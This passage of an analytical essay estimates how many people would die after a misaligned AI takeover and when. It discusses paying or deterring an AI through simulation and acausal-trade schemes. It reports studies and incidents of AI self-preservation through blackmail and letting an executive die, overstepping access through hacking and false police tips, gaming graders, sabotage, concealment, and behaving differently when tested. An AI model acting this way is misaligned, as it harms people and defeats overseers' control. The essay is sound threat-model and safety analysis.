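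Putting a kilogram into orbit now costs about $1,500. That price would have to fall to around $100 for data centres in orbit to cost the same as those on the ground. Forethought doubts that orbiting data centres will provide a meaningful share of computing before 2030, but thinks most new capacity could go into orbit during the 2030s. That forecast assumes that AI doesn't transform the economy first. An AI-run industry could build rockets much faster, but it would also have reasons to stay on Earth, because the ore and existing factories are there and broken chips would be hard to replace in orbit. An AI that feared a rival might choose whatever grew fastest over the next few months, even if that ruined the land its own factories stood on.

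Moving industrial growth to space early could delay the deaths by decades. If industry doubled every year and all new growth moved to space after five doublings, waste heat on Earth would level off at about half a percent of absorbed sunlight and cause less than half a degree of warming. The AI would need another 39 doublings to use as much power as the Sun gives off, so Earth would go dark about 44 years after the takeover. If growth stayed on Earth, the heat would be lethal after 11 years. Someone who was 50 at the takeover might therefore die of old age before the darkness came. With monthly doublings, the same move would delay the deaths only from about the fourteenth month to the forty-fourth.

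Taking Earth apart would come later still. It would need as much energy as the Sun gives off in a week, so an AI could hardly begin before it had built most of its swarm.

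## Whether anyone would pay an AI to spare people

An AI that doesn't care about people might still keep them alive if someone rewarded it. People on Earth would have nothing to offer after a takeover, so the reward would have to come from elsewhere. In the comments on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Greenblatt guessed that about 60 percent of the chance that an AI has a motive to spare people comes from such trade, and 40 percent from the AI's own concern for them.

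Three kinds of parties might pay an AI to spare people. Aliens the AI meets as it spreads through space could buy people, or copies of them, from it. Civilisations it will never meet could do something it values in their own part of reality in return, provided each side can predict what the other will do. This is called acausal trade, because neither party can affect the other. The AI's world might also be a simulation, and whoever runs it might reward an AI that treats people well.

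### A sale to aliens

An AI would need no unusual reasoning to sell people to aliens. Soares (2022) suggests in *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things* that an AI might scan human brains before killing everyone and keep the scans in case it later met someone who wanted them. Kind aliens might buy the scans and give the scanned people somewhere to live.

A sale like this would probably come too late to keep anyone's body alive. The nearest expanding aliens are probably at least 100 million light years away, because if they were more common, some would already have reached Earth. If they and the AI set out at about the same time and travelled at nearly the speed of light, they would meet after at least 50 million years. An AI could store brain scans for that long far more easily than it could maintain a living population. In that case, the death toll would reach 100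 percent early on, though some people might be revived from their scans at least 50 million years later.

Soares warns that aliens might want human minds for strange purposes, and that buyers with good intentions could be a small minority.

### Ten planets for one

The most detailed proposal for paying an AI comes from David Matolcsi (2024), in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*. Despite the title, it relies on a payment more than a trick. It works like this:

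1. Somewhere, a civilisation like humanity builds a superintelligence that shares its values, and goes on to control a large part of the universe.
2. It simulates many societies that are about to build their first powerful AI. The simulations are good enough that a young AI can't tell them from reality.
3. When a misaligned AI takes over a simulated world, the civilisation watches what it does.
4. The AI passes the test if it stops rival AIs, leaves people unharmed, and changes its own code so that it will let them live freely on Earth for at least a billion years. It must do this before it becomes clever enough to find out whether its world is real.
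5. An AI that passes gets ten planets in the real universe. One that harms people, or investigates the simulation first, gets at most a computer to run on.

A misaligned AI that takes over the real Earth then has a problem, because it can't rule out being in one of these tests. Let p be the probability that it is. If it spares people, it gains ten planets if its world is a simulation and gives up one if its world is real. Sparing people pays if:

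10 × p > 1 × (1 − p)

This is true when p is more than 1/11, or about 9 percent. If the reward were 100 planets, a probability of just over 1 percent would be enough.

The AI can estimate p from how often civilisations succeed and how many simulations they run. If a share q of civilisations succeed and each runs N simulated takeovers, then:

p = qN ÷ (qN + 1 − q)

In one example from Matolcsi, half of civilisations succeed and each runs two simulations, so p is two thirds. If only 1 percent succeeded and each ran ten simulations, p would be 9.2 percent, just enough for the AI to spare people.

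Combining the two formulas gives 10 × qN > 1 − q. The number of simulations is multiplied by the reward for each, so an AI that wants as many planets as possible should care only about the total. A million simulations that give ten planets each are worth the same to it as one that gives ten million. Soares and Greenblatt both concluded that the simulations are unnecessary for such an AI. A successful civilisation could instead predict which AIs would spare people and reward them, which is acausal trade. Matolcsi largely agrees, but doubts that the first AI to take over will reason this way. Some AIs might ignore a bargain with strangers in another world and still worry that someone is watching them.

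### Earlier versions, and why they were threats

Matolcsi traces the idea to Rolf Nelson, who proposed it on a mailing list in 2007. Nelson worked out an example on a blog whose posts include *Adam Elga on deterrence* (2007). In the example, an AI's only goal is to keep its reward signal on. Nelson scores a complete takeover as 1 for this AI, and a takeover that leaves people alive and free as 0.999. A friendly superintelligence would simulate the AI and switch off its reward if it harmed anyone. If p is the probability that the AI is in such a simulation, its expected score is 0.999 if it spares people and 1 − p if it doesn't, so a probability of just over 0.1 percent is enough to deter it.

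That threshold is about 90 times lower than the one for Matolcsi's offer, because Nelson's AI would gain almost nothing by killing people and could lose everything if it is in a simulation. An AI that wants to fill the universe with something would be harder to deter. The philosopher Nick Bostrom later discussed the idea in *Superintelligence*, calling it "anthropic capture". Alexey Turchin's *Message to Any Future AI* presents the argument directly to AIs that might read it, saying that they are probably in a simulation that tests their benevolence, nested inside an unknown number of others.

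Soares objects that planning to punish an AI for misbehaving is a threat, and that a sensible agent ignores threats because giving in to them invites more. A civilisation that had already survived would gain nothing from carrying out a threat that hadn't worked. Matolcsi avoids these problems by offering a reward and promising that even an AI that fails the test will end up glad to have existed.

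Soares's original post also focused on bargains in which people ask for much more. In one, they ask for half the universe and promise to spend some of their half on rewarding simulated copies of the AI. If the reward is 1 percent of the universe, the AI gets 51 percent by accepting and 100 percent by refusing. Asking for one planet in return for ten doesn't have this flaw, because the ten planets come from a world where people never lost control.

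### Whether the survivors could afford it

There might be too few generous civilisations to pay for everyone's rescue. Under the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, random events split history into branches, and in some of them humanity might keep control of AI. Soares points out that a 20 percent chance of success doesn't mean that 20 percent of branches succeed. Someone might give even odds that keeping control is easy enough for humanity to manage. If it turns out to be too hard, people fail in nearly every branch, and the few civilisations that survive would have to pay to spare people in a vast number of others.

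Soares suggested that doomed branches might be 75 lucky coin tosses away from success, which puts the odds against them at about 4 × 10²² to 1. At those odds, the survivors couldn't recover even one star for each lost world if they traded away everything they had. Ord's figures imply two billion trillion reachable stars, which would put the limit for recovering one star per world at 71 coin tosses.

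Sparing people could also require much more than a planet, because it might delay the AI's expansion. Matolcsi estimates that if aliens are competing for space, a year's delay loses at most one part in 100 million of the resources within reach. Volume grows with the cube of distance, so about three parts in 100 million is more accurate. The smallest payment that would leave the AI no worse off depends on how many civilisations succeed:

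| Share of civilisations that succeed | To make up for one star | To make up for a year's delay |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 star | 3 parts in 100 million of the survivors' resources |
| 10% | 9 stars | 1 part in 4 million |
| 1% | 99 stars | 3 parts in a million |
| 1 in a million | A million stars | 3% |
| 1 in a billion | A billion stars | 30 times everything they have |

If there are no alien rivals, a year's delay loses only one part in 5 billion, and survivors as rare as one in a billion could compensate the AI for it with a fifth of what they own. The offer therefore works over a huge range of odds if sparing people requires only a planet or a star, but over a much narrower range if it requires a year's delay.

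Matolcsi thinks success can't be as rare as Soares suggested, because history is so chaotic that a war over Taiwan or a persuasive speech to a president could change how AI develops. He adds that if no plausible run of luck could save a doomed world, one person's work on AI safety could hardly matter either, and that person might do more good by buying malaria nets. Soares replied that people can be unsure whether their world is doomed, and should act for the case in which it isn't. He also accepted that 75 coin tosses would probably be enough if they came fifty years earlier, because they could change who was born. But the survivors in those branches would be different people, and they would have many other lost populations to consider.

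Greenblatt suggested that civilisations could insure one another. Suppose three alien species each have a 50 percent chance of losing control to AI, and each agrees to rescue the others if it succeeds. If their outcomes are independent, the chance that all three fail and everyone dies is 12.5 percent. If the same unknown fact about AI determines all three outcomes, they succeed or fail together and the insurance doesn't help.

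Soares expects failures to be closely linked. He compared humanity to a lifelong smoker with a visible tumour who tries to join an insurance pool of healthy people. Greenblatt answered that people should buy the insurance at age ten, before anyone knows who will smoke. Humanity is still in roughly that position, because nobody yet knows whether it will succeed. But nobody can make the agreement now, so the pool depends on superintelligent descendants honouring a deal that their ancestors would have wanted.

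### Whether they would want to pay

The survivors might prefer to keep their planets for themselves. Soares suspects that one large flourishing universe is worth more than twice as much as two half-sized ones, which would make any such trade a poor use of resources. Matolcsi thinks the trade wouldn't need everyone's agreement. If the people alive today divided the universe equally, 80 of them would own about one part in 100 million, which is Matolcsi's figure for a year's delay. The corrected figure would require about 240 people. If half of civilisations succeed, a group that size could make the trade on its own.

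He also accuses Soares and Yudkowsky of inconsistency. They warn people that AI will kill their children, but if they wouldn't give up a billionth of the future to save those children, he says, they should admit that they care mainly about the future. Oliver Habryka defended Soares, arguing that a civilisation which fails can't save itself by clever reasoning. Trade only lets successful worlds share what they have, he argued, so it is no reason to worry less about failing.

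People who promise today to pay an AI for sparing humanity may no longer want to once they can. One commenter compared such a promise to a child's vow to spend a future fortune on comic books, which the adult would ignore. Matolcsi thought a rich adult might well keep a solemn childhood promise to spend one part in 100 million of a fortune on toys. After the discussion, he softened his own commitment. He now says that if humanity succeeds and no serious new objection appears, he will argue for the scheme and, if necessary, spend a significant fraction of his resources on it.

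The payers would also have to know what the AI wants. Soares imagined that one AI might want paperclips and another giant gold obelisks, so survivors could waste their resources on rewards of no value to the AI that killed their relatives. A commenter estimated that if it takes 100 bits to specify an AI's goals, there are about 10³⁰ possible AIs, and nobody could come close to affording ten planets for each.

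But each civilisation can pay a random selection of AIs rather than all of them, choosing each kind in proportion to how often it arises. A rare kind of AI would then be paid less often, but it would also have a world to give up less often, so the deal is equally good for rare and common kinds. In the simulated version, the AI can use its ten planets as it likes.

Soares then argued that survivors couldn't pick realistic AIs even at random. If gas has spread out from one corner of a box, it is easy to invent a plausible arrangement of its particles, but almost impossible to invent one that could have come from that corner. The simulated AIs might likewise all be ones that no real history would produce. Matolcsi offered a $100 bet, with judges to settle the dispute. Soares withdrew the objection while the two were drafting the terms, partly because the simulators could hide near a real alien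 planet and wait for its inhabitants to build an AI. He still thought a direct sale to nearby aliens would achieve the same thing more simply.

### Rival offers and disbelief

An AI that believes in simulators still has to guess what they want. Soares asks why they would reward kindness to humans and not the production of corkscrews. Matolcsi answers that an AI at the moment of takeover would naturally suspect that the simulators are descendants of a species like humans. A reader asked whether, by the same reasoning, people should already be kinder to crows, in case a civilisation descended from crows is testing them. Matolcsi doubted that such a civilisation would care much about its less intelligent relatives, whereas some of humanity's successors might remember fearing for their families.

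A victorious AI could also run its own simulations that reward young AIs for ignoring people. Matolcsi expects people to offer more than it would, because many humans would give up several planets to save one Earth. An AI that values every planet equally would be worse off if it gave up more than one planet for Earth.

The AI might instead work out that its world is real. Soares mentions possible tests, such as solving problems that take enormous computing power or watching how the stock market reacts to superintelligent trading. These would expose a simulation run on today's computers, but perhaps not one run by a civilisation that controls galaxies and can alter what the AI sees. If necessary, that civilisation could let life evolve on a real planet under fake stars.

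A bigger worry is that the AI might not be interested. Nelson's list of *Things that could go wrong* (2007) includes an AI whose makers built in the belief that its world is real, and one that evolved to behave as if it were. Matolcsi admits that people who are very shrewd in politics often dismiss simulation arguments, so an AI could be clever enough to seize power and still ignore the offer. Nobody has evidence of how an AI in that position would think.

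### A living person or a stored copy

Even after a successful trade, the AI might store people as data instead of keeping them alive. In the comments on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Raemon argued for storage on the grounds that possible buyers might want different things. Some might want a free and living humanity, but others might prefer an untouched copy from the day of the takeover to the descendants of people who had spent millions of years in shelters. Curious collectors might not care whether the people were happy. The AI could use the stored copies to rebuild humanity later for any buyer who wanted it alive.

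Greenblatt would be surprised if the highest bidder wanted to do something to people about as bad as killing them. He expects most of the total offered to come from bidders who want to give humans what humans want. Raemon replied that advanced aliens might respect human wishes only as much as humans respect the wishes of trees.

Matolcsi has said what he would pay for, which shows how a sympathetic buyer might value different outcomes:

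| What the AI does | Planets paid |
|---|---|
| Leaves everyone alive and free | 10 |
| Also improves Earth in ways people accept | 20 |
| Kills half of humanity in the takeover and leaves the rest free | 5 |
| Kills nearly everyone but leaves a free population | 2 |
| Kills everyone physically but runs them as conscious uploads | 2 |

With these rewards, an AI that can make uploads without giving up any of Earth may prefer the two planets it would get for uploading everyone to the ten it would get for leaving Earth intact. If it thinks there is a 5 percent chance that it is in a simulation, keeping Earth intact adds 0.4 planets to its expected reward but loses it 0.95 of a planet on average, so it would scan everyone and take Earth. If it put the chance at more than 11 percent, it would leave people where they were.

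Greenblatt thinks there is about a 75 percent chance that trade would lead AIs to spend more than a ten-billionth of their resources on keeping people alive, assuming the AIs care about acausal trade and nobody offers them more for a different outcome. Raemon thinks trade is less than 50 percent likely to save people from something like death, and would say under 1 percent if not for the chance that this whole way of thinking is mistaken.

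The conditions on Greenblatt's number matter a lot. If trade has a 75 percent chance of providing a motive and the AI's own concern independently has a 35 percent chance, the chance of at least one motive is 84 percent, close to Greenblatt's original 85 percent. If his conditions hold only half the time, and trade provides no motive otherwise, that chance falls to 59 percent. With his other inputs unchanged, expected fatalities rise from 50 to about 61 percent, compared with 71 percent if nobody pays. The true figure could be higher still because the two motives are linked, as Greenblatt agrees. If kindness is rare in minds generally, AIs are less likely to care about people and fewer civilisations will pay to save them.

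### Before or after the killing

The first possible failure Nelson lists is an AI that destroys the world before it has thought about simulations. It might later change its mind and recreate people, which Nelson counted as a partial success, but everyone alive at the takeover would already be dead.

A payment is least likely to save people during the takeover. Matolcsi expects an AI in a hurry to use weapons of mass destruction if they improve its chances, even though each death reduces its reward. If the AI thinks it is equally likely to be in a simulation or in reality, killing nearly everyone lowers its reward from ten planets to two, but an increase of one in 10²⁰ in its chance of winning the real universe is worth about 20 stars. Even a reward of a ten-millionth of the universe would stop the killing only if killing improved the AI's odds by less than one in ten million. A payment could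 still protect people whose deaths wouldn't help the AI, such as those in countries that pose no threat to it.

Acausal trade also requires good predictions about distant minds, and Greenblatt notes that an AI might not be able to make them during the takeover or immediately afterwards, when sparing people would mean giving up the most. The simulation argument, by contrast, works best early on, while the AI can't yet tell whether its world is real, so Matolcsi wants the AI to make a binding commitment before it becomes more capable.

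Trade has a better chance of preventing deaths from industrial expansion, because the AI would have months or years to think before its factories made Earth unlivable. Greenblatt thinks the AIs in the AI 2027 scenario could probably have worked out such a trade before they killed anyone.

An AI that had not bound itself could also delay its decision. One commenter pointed out that it could leave people alone until it was powerful enough to investigate possible trading partners, then kill every human if it found that nobody would pay. In that case, deaths would stay low during the years of uncertainty and then jump to 100 percent.

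## Whether the AI would be indifferent or hostile

If nobody offered an AI anything in return for keeping people alive, their fate would depend on whether it was indifferent to them or wanted them dead. An indifferent AI has a reason to kill people only when they threaten it or get in its way. If its factories were on the Moon and nobody on Earth could build a rival, it might ignore people for decades. A hostile AI would want to kill them wherever its factories were.

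Even a hostile AI might not attack on the first day. If it still needed human workers and was patient, it would wait until its robots could replace them, then kill everyone at once. Deaths would jump when the AI became self-sufficient, perhaps years before it needed the land people live on. A hostile AI would also be less likely to leave survivors, because it would search for even the isolated villages that an indifferent AI might ignore.

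An AI that wanted people to suffer might keep them alive, possibly well beyond a normal lifespan. Deaths would then fall below the normal rate, so one of the worst outcomes would look like one of the best on a graph of deaths over time. In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Greenblatt acknowledges that people could survive and still meet a fate as bad as death or worse.

### Where hostility could come from

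One of the two possible sources of hostility Greenblatt describes is training, which could give an AI strong, unintended preferences about people. Some of these preferences might require people to be dead or changed beyond recognition.

The other source is threats. If distant aliens care about humans, an AI that holds humans captive could threaten to hurt them unless the aliens meet its demands. Somebody else could also pay the AI to carry out such a threat. Greenblatt thinks the result would probably be worse than death. The possibility of threats also complicates the hope that kind outsiders will pay the AI to keep people safe, because the same kindness would make people useful as hostages.

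Greenblatt still considers hostility a small part of the risk. He thinks an AI that thought carefully about its values would probably settle on something more general than caring specifically about the people alive now. He also sees little reason, apart from threats, for anyone to want a powerless group killed.

Levin objects that this kind of analysis overestimates how rational AI would be. In Levin's view, when today's AI systems defy people, they have usually slipped into a persona that is hallucinating, psychotic or knowingly malicious. Levin thinks AI is already close enough to human level for future systems to share some of these faults. In one of Levin's examples, a physics experiment overturns an AI's whole understanding of the world, and the shock leads it to try to kill everyone, even at great risk to itself.

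If Levin is right, the AI's self-interest protects people much less. An AI in that state might kill the workers who keep its power on, or ignore a generous payment for sparing people. It would also be hard to predict when people would die. For example, if an AI in power had a 1 percent chance each year of turning on humanity, people would have a 61 percent chance of surviving 50 years but a 5 percent chance of surviving 300.

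An AI that often lost touch with reality would struggle to take over the world, so one that succeeded would probably be more stable than the average misbehaving AI. But it could still become unstable after taking over, when nobody could correct it or switch it off.

### Models that talk like villains

Some of the best evidence for Levin's malicious personas comes from a side effect of training. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-4o extra training on about 6,000 examples of code with security flaws that the user hadn't asked for. The examples didn't mention harming people. The researchers then asked the model a selected set of unrelated questions, and about a fifth of its answers were malicious. Some said AIs should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o almost never gave such answers. The effect disappeared when the examples included an innocent reason for the flawed code,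 such as a class on computer security.

Researchers call this emergent misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues (2026) also produced it in other ways, including in models that learn to reason by trial and error. The extra training seems to strengthen a character the model already knows how to play. In 80,000 Hours' *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning*, the researcher Owain Evans recounts that one model told itself it needed to adopt a "bad boy persona".

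*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) looked for this character inside four open models, using a tool that separates a model's internal activity into recognisable features. Training on bad data strengthened features related to deception, manipulation and sarcasm. When the researchers turned up individual features in well-behaved models, up to 62 percent of the answers became misaligned. Adjusting the features in misaligned models made those models behave almost normally again. The researchers also searched a million web documents for text that activated these features, and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

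*Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (Soligo et al., 2026) found that a model can in principle learn to write bad code and stay pleasant otherwise. But general misalignment is easier to learn because it fits the training examples better, and it is also harder to disturb.

These experiments make hostility more plausible than Greenblatt's argument suggests, because an AI could absorb a wish to dominate people from fiction without having a special fixation on them. But the villains in such stories often want to rule people, so an AI that acted out the wish to enslave humanity would have a reason to keep many people alive.

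The villain persona may also be shallow. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reproduced the effect but found that it depended heavily on minor details of the training data. A few good examples seemed to fix a misaligned model permanently, but much of that fix came from differences in answer length. After evening out the lengths, the researchers could repeatedly make models misaligned and then well-behaved again. Malice that comes and goes this easily fits Levin's picture of an erratic AI better than it fits an AI whose hatred lasts for decades.

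Asking an AI about its character would not reliably expose the problem either. Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, trained copies of one model on six kinds of bad data, including risky financial advice and bad medical advice. Some of the copies that gave harmful answers described themselves as misaligned, but others described themselves as aligned.

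### Letting someone die to avoid replacement

In 2025, Anthropic tested 16 models from several developers for "agentic misalignment." It gave them harmless business goals at fictional firms and access to email. The models then learned that the firm planned to replace them, or that its plans conflicted with their goals. According to beSpacific's *Agentic Misalignment*, at least some models from every developer turned against the firm when that was the only way to avoid replacement or reach their goals.

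In one scenario, emails revealed that a company executive was having an affair and suggested that the firm would soon shut the model down. The Jerusalem Post reports that Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail and similar misconduct in up to 96 percent of tests. In a more extreme scenario, an executive who planned to replace the model was trapped in a room and would soon die. The model could cancel the automatic call for help, and most of the models tested were willing to do so.

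The models gained something from the executive's death, so the test doesn't show that they wanted people dead. An AI that kills to keep power would have the same motive, and that motive is strongest around the time of the takeover. Anthropic also built the scenarios so that harm was almost the only way for a model to get what it wanted. An AI with effectively all power would have many other ways to protect itself, so these results are weak evidence of how it would treat people who could no longer threaten it.

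Self-protection is hard to distinguish from villainy, though. According to Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*, Anthropic believes the blackmail came from internet text that portrays AI as evil and keen to preserve itself. The model may have protected itself partly because AIs in stories do. Anthropic says it has completely removed the behaviour from newer models, which suggests that developers can train away some behaviour of this kind.

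### Harm in pursuit of a task

The most serious incidents of 2026 look more like indifference than hostility. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Investigators from Redwood and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, examined a week of the agents' activity. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that OpenAI had given the agents hacking exercises, some of which were accidentally impossible to complete. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

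The agents wanted to trick the program that graded them. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly to find out how that program worked. They recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but thought it would help the group. Some ruined their own chance of passing so they could gather information for the others. According to Greenblatt's summary, they rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans.

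The agents showed some concern for one another and very little for the company they attacked. After a takeover, AIs like these could kill people without wanting to, because each would be helping the others finish a job. The evidence is limited because the investigators relied heavily on the agents' written reasoning and didn't examine incidents before or after that week.

Anthropic found a similarly narrow focus on the assigned task in its own models. It searched about 481 million transcripts and found four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during security exercises. The models' instructions said they had no internet access, but a setup error had connected them. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed. Anthropic found recklessness and biased reasoning, but no sign that the models had goals beyond the task.

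Mythos 5 kept writing that it was in a simulation, despite considerable evidence that it wasn't. Anthropic re-ran the model from various points in the incident, with clearer signs that the systems were real. The model became more likely to mention possible harm, but it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In a later imitation of the exercise, Mythos 5 was willing to do something severely harmful about 80 percent of the time, compared with about 30 percent for two newer models.

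This incident is some evidence against Matolcsi's proposal, which relies on an AI's suspicion that it might be in a simulation to make it spare people. Mythos 5 used that suspicion as an excuse to behave worse. The incident doesn't refute the proposal, because nobody had offered the model a reward for good behaviour, but it shows that an AI can treat people as unreal when that helps it finish its work.

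Other cases fit the same pattern. In tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes milder behaviour, such as getting round access restrictions and submitting sensitive forms on real websites. In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a police department a false tip about a homicide, writing that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description in the area", according to IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026). Anthropic judged the effects of these milder cases to be minimal.

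Levin is right that such systems don't calmly weigh costs and benefits, since Mythos 5 misread plain evidence for hours. But its errors pushed it towards completing the exercise, not towards hurting anyone for its own sake. A ruling AI that made such errors would be most dangerous when people were in the way of a goal, much like an indifferent AI.

Cheating can also grow into something closer to active opposition. In 2025, Anthropic trained an experimental model that learned to cheat on coding tasks. Evans says that when researchers used it on real safety research, it tried to sabotage their work. IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'* reports that the model hid its intentions 70 percent of the time. As the headline indicates, the model's goal was reward and the researchers were obstacles to it, so an AI can persistently work against people without hating them.

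### Signs of concern for people

Seth Herd, who writes about alignment on LessWrong, thinks the debate over AI kindness has focused too much on all possible minds, when the first very powerful AIs will probably be language models or systems built on them. Like Christiano and Nesov, Herd expects these AIs to pick up some kindness from human writing, and adds that training to be helpful already makes today's models almost absurdly nice. Herd doesn't expect this to produce a fully aligned AI by default, but thinks it makes a slightly kind one much more likely, even if alignment efforts mostly fail.

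Good behaviour may also spread in the way that bad behaviour does. Qureshi, introducing an interview with Evans, describes the possibility of "emergent alignment", in which training a model to behave well in one narrow area makes it behave better in general. If that works, a model could be nice even in situations its trainers didn't think of.

A model that disobeys its user is misaligned in one sense, but it isn't necessarily indifferent to people. Some disobedient models have acted out of apparent concern for others. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes a scenario in which AI agents worked for a fictional founder who was closing a company and hiding a $35,000 payment to himself. In one run, GPT-5.5 first helped to send investors a misleading notice. After finding stronger evidence of fraud, it told the company's lawyer and warned the investors,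 although the founder had ordered it to stop.

An AI's concern can also extend to other AIs. In another scenario, models were asked to help with an experiment that would remove an AI's ability to say it no longer consented to something. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered in 19 of 20 runs, 11 times in secret. Ten of the other models never interfered secretly in a combined 200 runs, though many interfered openly. An AI that cared about both humans and AIs might still sacrifice humans if it thought the AIs mattered more.

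Mantas Mazeika and colleagues tried to measure AI models' priorities in *Utility Engineering* (2025). They made models choose between many pairs of outcomes and inferred from the choices how much each model valued each outcome. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. It also valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American.

These ratios are disturbing, but they come from forced choices between short descriptions, and a model might behave differently when it had to act. Even unequal concern could keep everyone alive. If an AI set aside a billionth of its resources for the group it valued most and a tenth as much for everyone else, the smaller share would still be enough for shelters, which would require about one part in 60 billion by the earlier estimate. The danger would be greater if the AI had to choose whom to save, for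 example during a war with a rival.

### Tests, reflection and power

A model that recognizes a test may hide how it would otherwise behave. In one version of Anthropic's blackmail test, Claude Opus 4 made threats in about 55 percent of the runs where it concluded that the situation was real, but in only 6.5 percent of those where it concluded that it was being tested. Anthropic later decided not to publish Claude Haiku 4.5's full results on the blackmail and murder scenarios because the model so often remarked that they were tests, according to a passage quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2025).

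The bias could also run the other way. A model that recognises the plot of a thriller might play the villain to fit the story. In 12 of its 20 runs in the experiment on AI consent, Gemini 3.1 Pro said that it might be in a test. It secretly sabotaged the work in 7 of those 12 runs (58 percent) and in 4 of the other 8 (50 percent), a difference far too small in so few runs to show whether the suspicion mattered. Lynch and colleagues also searched for scenarios that would make models misbehave, so their rates don't show how often models would do this in ordinary use.

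The real incidents only partly avoid the problem of artificial tests, because the Claude models often wrote that their surroundings were simulated. People could also still shut these AIs down. A model might behave well because it depends on people, or badly because they are a threat to it, and both reasons would disappear after a takeover.

The AI's values might also change. Herd considers it unclear what values a mind with many competing goals would settle on if it had long enough to reflect. Humans don't live long enough to reach that point, but an AI might reach it quickly. People might correct the AI's values as they changed, but not once it had taken power.

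Greenblatt argues that reflection would weaken an AI's hatred of the people now alive. The same argument could apply equally to fondness for them. An AI that reflected might lose both the villainous character it learned from fiction and the helpful one its developers trained into it. It would then be indifferent to people, and they could be safe from it only as long as its industry left them somewhere to live.

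## How long survivors would last

An indifferent AI might leave some people alive because finding the last villages wasn't worth the effort. An AI with some concern for people might keep them alive in shelters, reserves or settlements. Overlooked people would have to feed themselves with whatever remained on the planet, while kept people would depend on the AI. Nobody has studied the survivors of an AI takeover, but researchers have studied how people might survive other disasters, such as a nuclear winter or a worldwide loss of electricity.

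### Living without industry

Without electricity, most factories stop, and farmers soon run out of fertiliser, pesticides and fuel. In *Feeding Everyone if Industry is Disabled*, Cole, David Denkenberger (director of the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters) and colleagues assumed that yields would fall to preindustrial levels, about 60 percent below today's average. They estimated that farms could still grow 115 percent of the food humanity needs if people halved their waste and stopped turning edible crops into animal feed and biofuel.

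Much of that food would be far from the people who need it. A person needs about 2,100 kilocalories a day. North America could grow 5,500 for each inhabitant, but Africa only 1,800 and Europe 1,300. Under the plan, 440 million people would therefore move between continents on sailing ships while the world lived on about four months of stored food. The plan does not consider economics or politics.

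Later work suggests a somewhat smaller fall in yields. In *The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture* (2023), Moersdorf, Rivers and colleagues modelled maize, rice, soybeans and wheat, and found that yields would drop by 35 to 48 percent once stocks of fertiliser, pesticides and fuel ran out. Parts of Europe and the Americas could lose up to 75 percent, and most African countries would lose less. The model probably understates the losses because it leaves out improved crop varieties. In *Non Food Needs if Industry is Disabled* (2016), Abdelkhaliq, Denkenberger and colleagues concluded that food would be the hardest need to meet, and that nearly everyone could have water, shelter, basic health care and transport.

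These studies estimate what is technically possible. In *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would directly lead to human extinction?* (2020), Luisa Rodriguez tried to predict what people would do. In one case, a disaster kills half of humanity but leaves buildings and the climate intact. Rodriguez doubted that civilisation would collapse everywhere, but guessed that if it did, fighting over food would reduce the 4 billion survivors to between 10 and 100 million. That figure is very different from Cole's, mostly because the two make different assumptions about whether people would cooperate.

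The fewer people survive, the longer the remaining supplies would last. Stocks in shops and warehouses could support billions of people for months, or a few hundred million for up to a decade. For 800,000 people, there would be enough of even the scarcest supplies for 50 years, though they would spoil before then. Survivors could use this time to learn to farm, fish and hunt.

How long survivors would last depends heavily on their local knowledge. More than 100 members of the Franklin expedition died in the Arctic, where Inuit hunters had lived for centuries. But between 1 and 2 billion people are subsistence farmers who already know how to grow their own food. They are also unlikely to threaten a data centre, so an AI that killed only to protect its power might overlook the people best able to live without industry.

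### The smallest population that can last

Estimates of the smallest population that can persist range from about a hundred people to tens of thousands. Rodriguez uses 100 to 1,000. Vermeer, the RAND scientist, wrote of a few thousand in Scientific American.

One reason for the spread is that biologists often count something other than heads. A population's effective size, Nₑ, is the size of an idealised population, with random mating, that would lose genetic variety at the same rate. After t generations, the average level of inbreeding in it is:

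F = 1 − (1 − 1/(2Nₑ))ᵗ

Inbreeding brings out harmful genes that healthy parents can carry without knowing. A traditional rule in conservation sets a minimum effective population size of 50 in the short term, to limit new inbreeding to 1 percent per generation, and 500 in the long term, to keep enough genetic variety for the population to adapt. *Estimating the Effective Population Size Across Space and Time*, a study of chimpanzees in Guinea-Bissau, notes that some biologists have since doubled both numbers.

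The effective size is usually much smaller than the head count, because some members are too young or old to breed and others leave no offspring. According to *Minimum viable population size and population growth rate of freshwater fishes*, it averages about a tenth of the head count across 102 species. If that held for people, 1,000 survivors would have an effective size of 100. After ten generations, or about 300 years, their inbreeding would average 4.9 percent, less than the 6.25 percent for a child of first cousins. With 100 survivors, it would reach 40 percent, above the 25 percent for a child of a brother and sister.

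Other estimates come from people planning voyages to the stars, because a ship that takes centuries to arrive carries a closed population. Cameron Smith's *Estimation of a genetically viable population for multigenerational interstellar voyaging* (2014) recommends 40,000 people for a trip of about 150 years, a number meant to keep the travellers in good health through at least one severe catastrophe. The anthropologist John Moore had proposed only 150 to 180 people for a 200-year trip, according to *HERITAGE* (2017), which describes a computer program for testing such numbers.

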